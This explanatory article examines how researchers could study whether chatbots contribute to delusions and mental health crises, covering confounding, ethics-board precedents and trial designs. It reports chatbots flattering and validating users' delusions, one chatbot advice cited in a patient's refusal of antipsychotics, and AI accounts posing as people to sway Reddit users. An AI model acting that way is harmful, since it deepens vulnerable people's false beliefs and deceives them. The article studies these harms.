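# How to study whether chatbots cause delusions and mental health crises without inducing them

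## The question and why it is hard to answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT reply in fluent, personal language, at any hour and for as long as the user keeps typing. Some people have developed delusions, mania or suicidal crises during long conversations with them, and in many of the published accounts the chatbot agreed with the person's false beliefs or added to them. The press calls this "AI psychosis", but that is not a diagnosis. A more careful term is AI-associated delusion, meaning a delusion that begins, grows or takes its content during chatbot use, whatever part the chatbot played. Researchers do not yet know how much chatbots contribute. The most direct test, assigning people at random to a chatbot that might make them ill, would be unethical, so researchers have to study what happens when people use chatbots on their own.

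*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first cases from clinical practice. The patient, Ms. A, was a 26-year-old medical professional who took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit disorder. She had never been psychotic or manic. While severely short of sleep after being on call, she started using GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Along with ordinary queries, she asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. She pressed for more through another sleepless night. In some replies, the chatbot said that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was not possible. In others, it listed his "digital footprints" and described "digital resurrection tools" as emerging in real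 life. As her conviction grew, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later, she was admitted to a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could communicate with her brother. The delusions cleared with medication, and she went home after seven days.

Would Ms. A have stayed out of the hospital if the chatbot had replied that no such version of her brother existed and that she should sleep? Epidemiologists call the suspected cause of harm the exposure, and they call what would have happened to the same person under a different exposure the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual here, because Ms. A lived through that night only once, with the replies she received. She was also exhausted and on a stimulant, and she described having a longstanding leaning toward magical thinking.

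After her discharge, an outpatient psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, which by then ran on GPT-5, a model she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, short of sleep again after air travel, she once more believed that she was in contact with her brother, this time largely without the chatbot's encouragement. Pierre and colleagues take this as support for the possibility that the chatbot's role was more coincidental than causal. The relapse does suggest that she could become delusional again without much validation, but it is weaker evidence about the first episode. By the time she relapsed, she had already formed the belief once, had read the chatbot's earlier replies, and no longer had the protection of the antipsychotic.

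### Delusion, psychosis, mania and prodrome

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, as quoted in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Whether a belief is fixed matters as much as whether it is strange. A grieving sister who wonders whether her brother left a program behind has an odd hope, which becomes a delusion if no evidence can change her mind. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) summarizes the manual's account of psychosis, a broader state that involves at least one of delusions, hallucinations and disorganized speech, often with a steep decline in the person's ability to function.

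Mania is a state of abnormally high or irritable mood and increased energy, usually with very little sleep. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who had slept about five hours over six nights. He spoke fast and at length, his thoughts raced, and he believed his brain had been rewired and perfected. That belief was a fixed delusion, so he was psychotic as well as manic. Studies of harm often count crises, meaning acute events such as an episode like his, a suicide attempt or an emergency psychiatric admission.

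A first psychotic episode often follows a prodrome, a period of weeks to years with milder symptoms such as suspiciousness, withdrawal from friends or strange ideas that the person still half doubts. For many disorders related to schizophrenia, the prodrome falls in adolescence and early adulthood, which is also when people use generative AI most, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*. *Association of Environment With the Risk of Developing Psychotic Disorders* found that half of the people with a first episode in rural eastern England had reached psychiatric services before the age of 24. Many people will therefore be heavy chatbot users in the months before a first episode even if the chatbot does nothing to bring it on.

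### Three causal questions

People who ask whether chatbots cause psychosis may have any of three questions in mind:

1. Does chatbot use, with everything that comes with it, raise a person's risk of a crisis?
2. Does a particular behavior of the model raise the risk? The usual suspect is validation, a reply that affirms or elaborates a user's false belief, as against a neutral or challenging reply to the same message.
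3. Does the chatbot change only the content of a delusion that would have come anyway, so that a man who would have believed that the television was addressing him believes it of ChatGPT?

Using a chatbot and having it validate false beliefs can have different effects on the risk of a crisis. Suppose a chatbot validates the false beliefs of half its users and challenges those of the other half, and that validation raises the risk by 50% while challenge lowers it by 50%. A study comparing users with non-users would find no overall effect, even though users whose beliefs were validated had three times the risk of those whose beliefs were challenged. Chatbot use can also be harmful when validation matters little. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, describe a 30-year-old software developer who talked to a chatbot for hours a day, often late at night,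 and came to believe that her husband was secretly writing its replies. They think chronic sleep loss probably contributed a good deal to her breakdown. If it was the main cause, then chatbot use harmed her, and more skeptical replies might have made little difference unless they also led her to sleep more.

A developer can act most directly on the model's behavior. It can train a model to stop affirming delusions and compare the new version with the old one before release. Replies do vary between models. Shah and Morrin's patient later put the same prompt into a different model and got a reply suggesting that he see a doctor. If chatbot use itself is harmful, whatever the replies, a developer has less precise measures, such as breaks, time limits or turning some users away, and much of the decision lies with regulators, clinicians and families. If chatbots only shape the content of delusions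 that people would have had anyway, changing the replies will not reduce the number of people who fall ill.

What a chatbot says can still do harm even if it doesn't cause the illness. In 2021 a British teenager broke into Windsor Castle intending to kill the queen, after a chatbot had reinforced his claim to be an assassin. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, uses the case in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) to illustrate how a chatbot can help turn an idea into an action. Shah and Morrin's patient refused an antipsychotic in the emergency department and gave the chatbot's advice as one of his reasons. Both men might have fallen ill anyway, but their illnesses might have taken a safer course without a chatbot. A study that records only whether people become psychotic, and not when, for how long or with what consequences, would miss this kind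 of harm.

### Trigger, amplifier or only a theme

Torous, who specializes in psychosis, expected a wave of patients when the news reports began, but it never came. He and two colleagues have proposed sorting cases by the chatbot's role. As a catalyst, it sets off symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness. As an amplifier, it worsens an existing illness. It can also be a co-author, which develops a harmful story with the user, or the object of the delusion. The roles differ in what would have happened without the chatbot. Torous imagines a person developing schizophrenia who decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. That person would probably develop schizophrenia without the chatbot too. He also imagines someone whose illness is well under control until they stay up all night in a romance with a chatbot, losing sleep and contact with other people. Without the chatbot,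 that person might have stayed well. Torous considers true catalysts very rare.

Skeptics note that delusions have long incorporated the technology of their time. Torous remarks that no one would reasonably say radio or television makes people psychotic because some patients believe the set is talking to them. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, argue on these grounds that "AI psychosis" is a new form of a familiar illness. *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* cites evidence from a recent group of patients that delusions about technology are now common and may be increasing. On the skeptics' view, chatbots were bound to appear in delusions once hundreds of millions of people talked to them.

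Other clinicians find it plausible that the replies make things worse. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the Danish psychiatrist who raised the possibility in 2023, says in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* that he is "quite certain" of a causal relationship, but that his opinion is uninteresting until someone tests it. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) propose a mechanism. The model picks up the user's wording and style. It generates new material from the user's history and ideas, and can do so indefinitely. It is also sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with and flatter the user where a friend might object. They suggest that these tendencies together could form a spiral in which each round leaves the belief more elaborate and the user more certain. Pierre and colleagues read Ms. A's chat logs and concluded that the chatbot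 had played a "facilitating or mediating role" in forming her delusions, unlike the television in older cases.

The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Carlbring and Andersson accept that a technology that talks back may change the risk. Augustin and colleagues write that no reported case has established causation, and that the chatbot may have triggered the illness, amplified it or simply become part of it. Radio and television also featured in delusions, so the presence of AI in a delusion does not show that AI caused it. But that precedent cannot show that validation is harmless, because a television cannot answer a viewer who asks whether it is sending him messages. The proposed spiral is a reason to look for an effect, but it gives no estimate of the effect's size. To learn more, researchers have to compare people who had different exposures, and such comparisons are prone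 to several well-known errors.

### How a harmless chatbot could look dangerous

Many people turn to heavy chatbot use because they are lonely, sleepless or distressed, and those conditions themselves raise the risk of delusions and mental health crises. Epidemiologists call this problem confounding by indication, meaning that the condition that leads people to an exposure also raises their risk of the outcome. The term comes from the study of medicines, where patients on a drug often do worse than other people because they were sicker to begin with.

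A related problem is reverse causation, in which the emerging illness drives the chatbot use. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training in San Francisco and one of the doctors who published Ms. A's case, gives the example of a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers when a manic episode is starting. The showers are an early sign of the mania rather than its cause, and long nights with a chatbot may be another such sign. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in the early stages of a first psychotic episode often type their delusional worries into search engines. Chatbots now receive such queries too. Sarma also allows that a chatbot could worsen an episode that was coming anyway, or bring it on sooner.

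An invented example shows how large the error can get. In a group of 10,000 people, 1,000 are in a prodrome and have a 10% risk of a crisis over the coming year, while the other 9,000 have a 0.1% risk. Half of the people in a prodrome use chatbots heavily, compared with a tenth of the others. Chatbots have no effect on anyone in this example.

| | Heavy chatbot users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
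| In a prodrome | 500 people, 50 crises | 500 people, 50 crises |
| Not in a prodrome | 900 people, 0.9 crises | 8,100 people, 8.1 crises |
| All | 1,400 people, 50.9 crises (3.6%) | 8,600 people, 58.1 crises (0.7%) |

A researcher who knows only who used chatbots and who had a crisis sees just the bottom row, where heavy users have 5.4 times the risk of everyone else. All of that difference comes from the prodrome. The upper rows show that heavy users and everyone else have the same risk once they are separated by prodrome, 10% among people with one and 0.1% among people without.

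Researchers can try to correct for this by measuring the prodrome and comparing people with the same result, but the correction is only as good as the measurement. Suppose a questionnaire detects half of the people in a prodrome and never flags anyone else. Of the 9,500 people it clears, 500 are in a prodrome. Heavy users among the cleared have a crisis rate of about 2.3%, against 0.4% for the others, a ratio of 5.7. Averaging over the flagged and cleared groups with a standard weighting lowers the ratio to about 2.1. The researchers would then report that heavy use doubled the risk even after they adjusted for early symptoms.

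This problem is worse in studies of validation. A chatbot can validate a false belief only after the user has voiced one, so comparing users who received validation with users who did not largely means comparing people who have delusions with people who do not. It is fairer to compare users who voiced similar beliefs but got different replies. Even then, the user influences the reply. Ms. A urged the chatbot to use "magical realism energy", and Augustin and colleagues cite evidence that models give more sycophantic replies to people who state their beliefs with more certainty. The most convinced users, who may be the most ill, would then receive the most validation.

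Some cases are more likely than others to be recorded or reported in the news, a problem called ascertainment bias. Torous complains that any episode involving AI at all is now labeled "AI psychosis". A chatbot also leaves a transcript that a family can show to a doctor or a journalist, whereas a phone call with a friend who encouraged the same belief leaves no record. Cases can also be missed, because clinicians who never ask about chatbots will seldom record their use. Torous saw no wave of cases in Boston. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed a rise, searched their records and found such cases rare overall. Without knowing how each place looked for cases, researchers cannot tell whether the patients differed or the clinicians just asked different questions.

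### Why rarity makes every design harder

In *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019) pooled studies of how often adults develop a psychotic disorder for the first time. They estimated 26.6 new cases per 100,000 person-years (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7), where a person-year is one person followed for one year. At that rate, 10,000 people would have fewer than three first episodes in a year, far fewer than the 109 crises in the invented population above.

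If heavy chatbot use doubled the rate, then by the usual formula a study would need about 88,000 person-years among heavy users, and as many among comparable non-users, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. For a 20% increase, it would need about 1.6 million in each group. Following a smaller group for longer does not help much. *Incidence and characteristics of bipolar disorder in middle-aged adults* followed 3,615 people for an average of 11 years, and five of them developed bipolar disorder. With so few cases, one misdiagnosis or one dropout can change the result, and a bias that would hardly matter in a study of a common illness can be larger than the effect being studied.

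The background rate of psychosis changes over time, and estimates of it depend on how cases are counted. *Change in incidence rates for psychosis in different ethnic groups* found that the rate in southeast London rose by more than a quarter, from 49.4 to 63.1 per 100,000 person-years, over roughly a decade ending in 2012, years before ChatGPT existed. Jongsma and colleagues found that studies based on population registers, which cover all contacts within a health system, reported about two and a half times as much schizophrenia as studies that counted people arriving at a psychiatric service for the first time. A researcher who compares rates before and after chatbots spread could mistake either kind of difference for an effect of chatbots.

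ChatGPT has so many users that some would develop psychosis even if it had no effect on them. More than 800 million people used it each week by late 2025. At the pooled rate, which comes mostly from European studies, more than 200,000 of them would have a first episode of psychosis each year, or about 4,000 each week. Some would have spent the preceding nights talking to the chatbot. Coincidence alone could therefore produce many striking case reports, and a true effect would add more without making any single report look different.

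Researchers can use fewer participants if they measure something more common than a crisis, such as delusional statements in a chat or scores on a symptom questionnaire, or if they study people whose risk is already high. But a message that sounds delusional is much less serious than a hospital admission, and an effect in patients who have been psychotic before may not occur in people who have never been ill.

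## What research ethics boards have allowed

Ethics boards would almost certainly refuse a randomized trial that risked a full psychotic episode, but they have no general rule against making research volunteers unwell. For decades they have let psychiatrists inject healthy people, and some people with schizophrenia, with drugs that cause psychotic symptoms. More recently, they have approved randomized trials of chatbots that measured loneliness and emotional dependence. These precedents suggest how much of the question about validation an experiment could answer, and how much researchers must study by observation.

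### The tests a board applies

In the US, university researchers who want to study people normally need approval from an institutional review board, a committee that must include at least one non-scientist and one person from outside the institution. Many other countries have similar committees. Under federal regulations called the Common Rule, the board checks that the researchers have kept risks as low as a sound design allows. It then weighs the remaining risks against any benefit to the participants and the importance of what researchers could learn.

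What a board allows depends largely on whether a study carries more than minimal risk. The Common Rule defines minimal risk as harm or discomfort no more likely or severe than people encounter in daily life or in routine medical and psychological tests. A questionnaire about loneliness usually meets this definition, but an attempt to induce a delusion does not. Studies of ordinary chatbots are harder to classify. A researcher could argue that half an hour with ChatGPT is part of daily life because so many people use chatbots, but that argument is much weaker if the researcher has altered the chatbot to agree with everything.

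Participants must also consent, meaning they know what may happen to them, agree freely and can leave when they like. Consent requires capacity, the ability to understand the study and weigh its risks. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *An Overview of the Issues*, part of a 1998 report to the US president, distinguishes people who have lost this capacity completely from people whose capacity is limited, is expected to fail or fluctuates. Psychotic and manic illnesses often make capacity fluctuate, and a person can lose it within days.

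For trials that compare treatments, boards look for equipoise, which means that experts disagree about which treatment is better or safer. A trial comparing chatbot replies that validate a delusion with replies that question it would fail this test, because hardly anyone thinks that affirming a delusion helps the patient. Experts disagree only about whether it does harm or makes no difference. Boards can still approve a study that lacks equipoise. In the ketamine studies described below, nobody thought that the drug might help the participants with schizophrenia who received it, so the boards had to decide whether the knowledge was worth a small, temporary harm.

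Finally, a risky trial needs stopping rules, written in advance, that specify which events will make the researchers withdraw a participant or halt the whole study. These rules protect people poorly when the outcome is rare and grave. Suppose a trial splits its participants evenly between a validating and a skeptical chatbot, and the researchers will stop once the difference in crises is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They couldn't stop until at least six people had had a crisis, even if all six were in the same group, because a split of five to none would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

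### Volunteers given ketamine and THC

Donald Rosenstein of the US National Institute of Mental Health described psychiatric symptom-provoking studies, usually called challenge studies, to the commission in 1998. His definition in *Psychiatric Symptom Provoking Studies* covers any "psychological, physiological, or pharmacological challenge" that researchers use to elicit symptoms and learn about their causes in the brain. A trial that used a chatbot to bring on delusions would closely resemble these studies, with conversation in place of a drug.

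The best-studied drug is ketamine, an anesthetic that in smaller doses causes symptoms resembling schizophrenia. *Association of Ketamine With Psychiatric Symptoms and Implications for Its Therapeutic Use* (Beck, Hindley and colleagues, 2020) pooled 36 placebo-controlled studies in which 725 healthy volunteers received it intravenously. Their "positive" symptoms, such as delusions, suspicion and disordered thinking, rose by about 1.5 standard deviations but passed quickly. On one common scale, the total score rose by 18 points on average, roughly the difference between a mildly and a markedly ill patient. Beck and colleagues used the highest dose and the peak score from each study, so these figures are near the maximum.

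Far fewer studies gave ketamine to people who already had schizophrenia. At the Maryland Psychiatric Research Center, 30 inpatients received a total of 90 infusions, at doses of 0.1 to 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. *Long-Term Outcome of Patients Who Receive Ketamine during Research* (Lahti, Warfel and colleagues, 2001) reports that positive symptoms were 30% higher 20 minutes after a middle dose than after placebo, and returned to their starting level by 90 minutes. Anxiety did not rise measurably, and no serious adverse event occurred. Five patients declined further infusions, four of them because they found the drug unpleasant.

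Some patients recovered more slowly than the averages suggest. An earlier report from the same center, *Subanesthetic doses of ketamine stimulate psychosis in schizophrenia* (1995), describes several patients with delayed or prolonged effects lasting 8 to 24 hours, including worse psychosis with visual hallucinations. The symptoms closely resembled those of the patients' past episodes. In the later report, two patients had stronger delusions during the first day, but none of the delayed effects needed treatment or lasted beyond 48 hours.

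The center used several safeguards for these infusions. Patients lived on a research ward, where staff could watch them for days afterward. Several members of staff explained the study on separate occasions, with relatives present where possible, and patients then had to list its main features and risks in their own words. In 1998, about six years after its first ketamine infusion, the center created two more roles. A clinician from the state's mental health administration judged whether each patient was capable of consenting, and an ombudsman followed patients through the research.

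Lahti and colleagues looked for lasting harm by comparing 25 of the patients with 25 others who had joined different studies on the same ward. The two groups had similar symptoms, ward incidents and medication doses over about eight months. This is reassuring about average outcomes but is weaker evidence about rare ones, because seeing no serious events among 30 people would be statistically compatible with a true risk of nearly 10% per person. The comparison was also retrospective, and the ratings were not blinded. Patients in the ketamine group had joined an average of 4.4 studies, compared with 2.8 for the others, so they may have been people who coped well with research. Lahti and colleagues write that their study is too small to rule out negative effects.

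Researchers have done similar work with THC, the main intoxicating ingredient of cannabis. *The Impact of THC and CBD in Schizophrenia* summarizes a 2005 trial in which D'Souza and colleagues gave THC intravenously to 22 healthy people and 13 medicated outpatients with schizophrenia or a related disorder. Participants received 2.5 milligrams, 5 milligrams and a placebo, at least a week apart. The researchers excluded anyone who had ever had a cannabis use disorder. THC worsened positive symptoms in both groups, especially in the patients. *Descriptive Psychopathology of the Acute Effects of Intravenous Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol Administration in Humans* reports a London experiment, done with ethics approval, in which all but one of the volunteers had at least mild symptoms within 20 minutes and 19% had moderate to severe ones.

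By the late 1990s these studies were drawing strong criticism. Carpenter (1999), in *The schizophrenia ketamine challenge study debate*, called challenge studies perhaps the most hotly debated issue in the protection of psychiatric research subjects. Critics feared that vulnerable people were suffering distress and lasting harm, with no benefit to themselves and without valid consent. In a study at the University of California, Los Angeles, researchers had taken patients off their medication. One participant killed himself well after the study ended, and federal officials investigated. In 1998 the Boston Globe ran a series on psychiatric research titled "Doing Harm".

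The National Bioethics Advisory Commission answered with 21 recommendations that same year. It asked boards to give "heightened scrutiny" to studies designed to provoke symptoms, rather than ban them, and to refuse studies of people with mental disorders when other volunteers would do. For any study above minimal risk, an independent professional should normally assess each person's capacity to consent. Researchers should heed every objection to taking part, even from someone who lacks that capacity. The commission also wanted a national panel to review the hardest cases, but the panel could never approve a study "that reasonable, competent persons would decline to enter". The Common Rule still has no separate chapter on mental disorders of the kind the commission had in mind, but the commission's recommendations are a useful standard for judging a chatbot study.

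### Why weeks of conversation are different

A ketamine infusion is brief, reversible and supervised. The researcher chooses the dose, knows roughly when the effect will peak and has a nurse in the room. The body then clears the drug on its own, but a false belief does not fade on a predictable schedule. Ms. A, who believed she could reach her dead brother, relapsed three months after her first episode. People who fall ill over weeks may also lose a job or leave a marriage, and treatment does not restore either.

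The right to withdraw, and the commission's rule that researchers must heed every objection, would not protect a participant whose illness removed the wish to object. A patient who dislikes ketamine can refuse the next infusion, but a participant who has come to believe that the chatbot is revealing a hidden truth will want to continue, and may see the researcher who ends the conversation as part of a plot.

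The commission proposed that a person could authorize a class of research in advance, while still well, and name a relative or friend to monitor their participation and withdraw them if necessary. A chatbot trial might give that person access to the conversations. It might also end someone's participation at the first sign of a fixed belief. Each precaution would make the trial safer but less able to study psychosis. If the trial stopped everyone at the first sign of a fixed belief, it could measure how often such beliefs arose but not how often they would have developed into psychosis.

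Cannabis researchers face the same limit. Experiments show that a single dose of THC can cause brief psychotic symptoms, but families and policymakers mostly want to know whether years of heavy use cause lasting illness. *Gone to Pot*, a review of cannabis and psychosis, describes an experiment on that as "neither ethical nor feasible". Researchers instead compare heavy users with other people. Similarly, a one-evening experiment with a validating chatbot could show that validation makes people surer of a strange idea that night, but it would leave open whether months of validation make anyone psychotic.

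### Two experiments without consent

Some experimenters have studied far more people by not asking for their consent. In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week, hiding some of their friends' positive posts from one group and some of the negative posts from another. *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negatively, using about one fewer positive word in every thousand.

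Two of the three authors had ties to Cornell University, but Cornell's board never reviewed the experiment. It decided the project was outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes and the Cornell researchers had worked only with the results. The Common Rule does not generally bind a company that uses its own money, so firms can also test product changes on their users without a board's approval. Instead of seeking consent, the authors cited the data policy that every user accepts on joining. Facebook picked the users at random, did not screen them for depression and gave them no chance to opt out. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern about consent, and Facebook set up an internal review process for research.

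The University of Zurich experiment came closer to the chatbot problem because its subjects unknowingly argued with a language model. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to dispute their opinions. The accounts posed as people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counselor. For some replies, the researchers first used a second model to guess the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments, and nobody on the forum had agreed to take part.

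An ethics commission at the university had reviewed the plan in April 2024 and advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the team did not follow all of it. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers also started guessing users' personal details without consulting the commission again. When the moderators complained, the university at first defended the project, saying it was valuable and its risks were minimal. After the moderators went public in April 2025, Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team gave up plans to publish. The commission said it would review such studies more strictly.

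Neither experiment's results show whether it hurt anyone. Facebook counted words in posts, and the Zurich team counted changed opinions. Neither could detect a user who became distressed and stopped posting. In a study of crises, this would be a scientific failure as well as an ethical one, because the people of most interest would disappear from the data.

Ethics boards still allow some experiments on people who have not enrolled, if the intervention is trivial. For *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), Oda, Makovi and colleagues began sending one-dollar awards to Reddit users in April 2025, the month of the Zurich scandal. The awards came from either an account that looked human or an openly identified bot, with a message that praised the user or said they had won a lottery. The team had ethics approval, avoided forums on politics, mental health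 and self-help, and screened posts for sensitive topics with a word list and then with GPT-4. Several problem cases still got through, and the researchers had to remove them. Filters like these may be good enough when the worst outcome is an unwanted award, but they would be a poor defense against sending validation to a stranger in the early stages of mania.

### Chatbot trials that boards approved

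An independent commercial ethics board approved a trial by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose participants consented. The researchers asked volunteers to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

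Participants gave explicit consent for the researchers to analyze their conversations, and OpenAI removed identifying details before passing the data to MIT. The consent form and every survey listed sources of mental health support. The team also checked for extreme use each day and saw none. The only stated entry requirements were that participants be adults and fluent in English, so the trial relied more on mild exposure and monitoring than on excluding vulnerable people.

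Participants had little exposure, averaging 5.3 minutes a day. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, while some people in published cases talked to a chatbot for hours into the night. If all 2,539 people who enrolled had stayed for four weeks, they would have contributed about 195 person-years. At the pooled rate that Jongsma and colleagues found for first psychotic episodes, that would produce an average of 0.05 cases, or one case in about 20 such trials. The absence of any reported psychosis is therefore not evidence that GPT-4o was safe.

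Only 981 of the 2,539 participants finished the study and were included in the analysis. The researchers excluded people who missed the daily task three days in a row or failed to return a survey within 72 hours. A participant who was becoming ill, or whose family had taken the phone away, might well do both. A trial meant to detect crises would have to follow up everyone who dropped out, since any of them could have had a crisis.

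People who used the chatbot longer each day ended the study lonelier and more dependent on it, and this finding drew the most attention. But participants chose how long to talk, so randomization does not rule out other explanations for this result. Lonely people may have talked more, which would be confounding by indication again. Fang and colleagues also adjusted for daily use when they compared voice with text. That adjustment is risky because the assigned version changed how long people talked, from 4.4 minutes with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice, so the adjusted comparison is no longer strictly between randomized groups. Comparing everyone by the version they received would be safer, though it would answer a simpler question.

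The closest anyone has come to randomizing validation is a set of experiments on sycophancy by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), published in Science as *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Some of the roughly 2,400 participants read replies to a described dispute, and others discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. The experiments randomized whether the chatbot took the person's side or responded more critically. People who received the sycophantic replies were more convinced they had been right and less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated those replies as better and were more inclined to use such a chatbot again.

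These experiments are relevant to the proposed spiral in which a user's belief and a chatbot's agreement feed each other. The replies were assigned at random, so a stubborn personality cannot explain the difference. The experiments show that agreement from a chatbot can raise certainty after a single exposure, and that people like it, which could bring them back for more. They do not show that the effect accumulates over weeks, or that it carries over from a belief such as "I was right about my sister" to a delusion. The possible harm was small, since someone might stay angry a little longer after the kind of reply that commercial chatbots were already giving.

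### What can still be randomized

Based on these cases, researchers could run short experiments with mild outcomes. They could recruit healthy adults and give them an odd but harmless claim, such as that a run of coincidences has a hidden pattern. They could vary only whether the chatbot affirms the claim, questions it or changes the subject. They would then measure how certain participants are of the claim that evening and a week later, explain the manipulation and check that nobody still believes the claim. Everyone should talk to the chatbot for the same number of minutes, so that the effect of validation can be separated from the effect of time spent talking.

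Volunteers would need careful screening, which is imperfect. In *Ketamine Effects on Memory Reconsolidation Favor a Learning Model of Delusions*, a Cambridge team recruited 18 people who reported no psychiatric illness, then excluded one after discovering a history of it. Screening can also make the results misleading, because if validation is dangerous mainly to people in a prodrome, an experiment that excludes them could find no harm and make validation seem safer than it is.

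A better way to study serious outcomes is to randomly assign some users to a safer chatbot. Suppose a company's current chatbot affirms three in ten false beliefs and a new version affirms one in ten. Randomly assigning some users to the new version allows the same comparison as a trial that exposes people to more validation, but leaves nobody worse off than they would have been anyway. If the new version leads to fewer crises, something it changed was contributing to them. To attribute the drop to reduced validation, the researchers would have to keep other features the same, since a version that also reminds people to sleep might reduce crises by improving their sleep.

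Protective trials can also have equipoise, because psychiatrists may agree that a chatbot should not endorse a delusion and still disagree about what it should do instead. Flat contradiction might lead some people to doubt the delusion but drive others to a more agreeable chatbot. A gentler reply might keep people talking without weakening the belief. Such a trial might admit people who have already been psychotic, because a good answer could help them. A board would be unlikely to let researchers expose the same people to extra validation. The commission recommended more leniency for research that offers participants a direct medical benefit.

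A trial that admits such patients can be much smaller. In the general population, detecting a halving of first psychotic episodes would take about 177,000 person-years in each group, by the same formula as before. This would mean following more than two million people per group for a month, which only a large company could manage. If a fifth of some group of patients would relapse within a year, a trial could detect a halving of relapses with about 200 patients in each group. However, the result would be about relapse and might not hold for people who have never been ill.

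Researchers have already randomized some protective measures. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which warning people before an immersive AI conversation ended reduced their sense of loss, especially among those most attached to it. Researchers can also remove the exposure. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks and found a small improvement in well-being. A similar trial could pay heavy chatbot users to stay off chatbots after midnight. It would test the effect of use, including lost sleep, but provide little evidence about the effect of the chatbots' replies.

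Withholding a safeguard from the comparison group is hard to defend once there is good evidence that it works. Researchers can instead randomize the order in which people receive it, so that everyone has it within a few months and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. If early results show that the safeguard works, the trial stops and everyone still waiting gets it immediately.

### Studying people already in crisis

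When people have already fallen ill, researchers can study what happened without exposing anyone to a chatbot. The remaining risks are loss of privacy, distress, and a researcher failing to act after learning that someone is in trouble.

Hospital records are the simplest case. Under the Common Rule, a board can waive consent if the study carries minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver and does not harm patients' rights or welfare. If the records identify patients, the researchers must also need the identifying details. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, obtained such a waiver at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They searched the records of 215,712 psychiatric patients to find a few dozen whose notes mentioned AI. Asking every patient for consent would have been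 nearly impossible, and it would have biased the study because people who are still paranoid are presumably among the least likely to let strangers read their notes.

Published results can identify patients even when researchers leave out names. If a table lists only one patient of a certain ethnicity, a colleague or neighbor may know who that is. Many data holders therefore require small-cell suppression, which means hiding any count below a threshold. The US agency that runs Medicare, for instance, does not let researchers publish counts of 1 to 10 from its data. Researchers often have to hide a second number too, because anyone who sees a total of 28 patients and 19 men can work out that nine were women.

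With so few cases, this protection removes a lot of information. Bergson and colleagues printed counts as small as one. The Medicare rule, which did not apply to them, would have removed more than half of the counts they gave for the 28 patients whose psychosis was reportedly made worse by chatbot use. One of the counts removed would have been the number of patients judged to have been well before using the chatbot, which was three. A reasonable compromise is to merge or drop details such as ethnicity when they don't bear on the argument, and to keep the few small counts that do.

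Chat logs reveal far more than a table does. Users can consent to donating their own logs, but a board should ask what state they were in when they consented. Someone who still believes that a chatbot helped them discover new physics may be eager for scientists to read the proof, and may regret sharing it after recovering. Researchers can ask for consent again some months later and let donors withdraw. Donors cannot consent for the spouses, friends and employers mentioned in their logs, so researchers need to remove details about those people too.

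The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person, so a US researcher may need no board approval to study a dead person's chatbot conversations. Privacy law still protects the person's medical records, and relatives usually decide who sees the chats. Some logs become public through the courts. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, quoted his ChatGPT conversations at length in their lawsuit against OpenAI. Such excerpts can show what a chatbot wrote, but lawyers selected them to win a case, so a researcher would need the full log to see how often it replied differently. An ethics board could still usefully review such a study, because the logs also include living family and friends.

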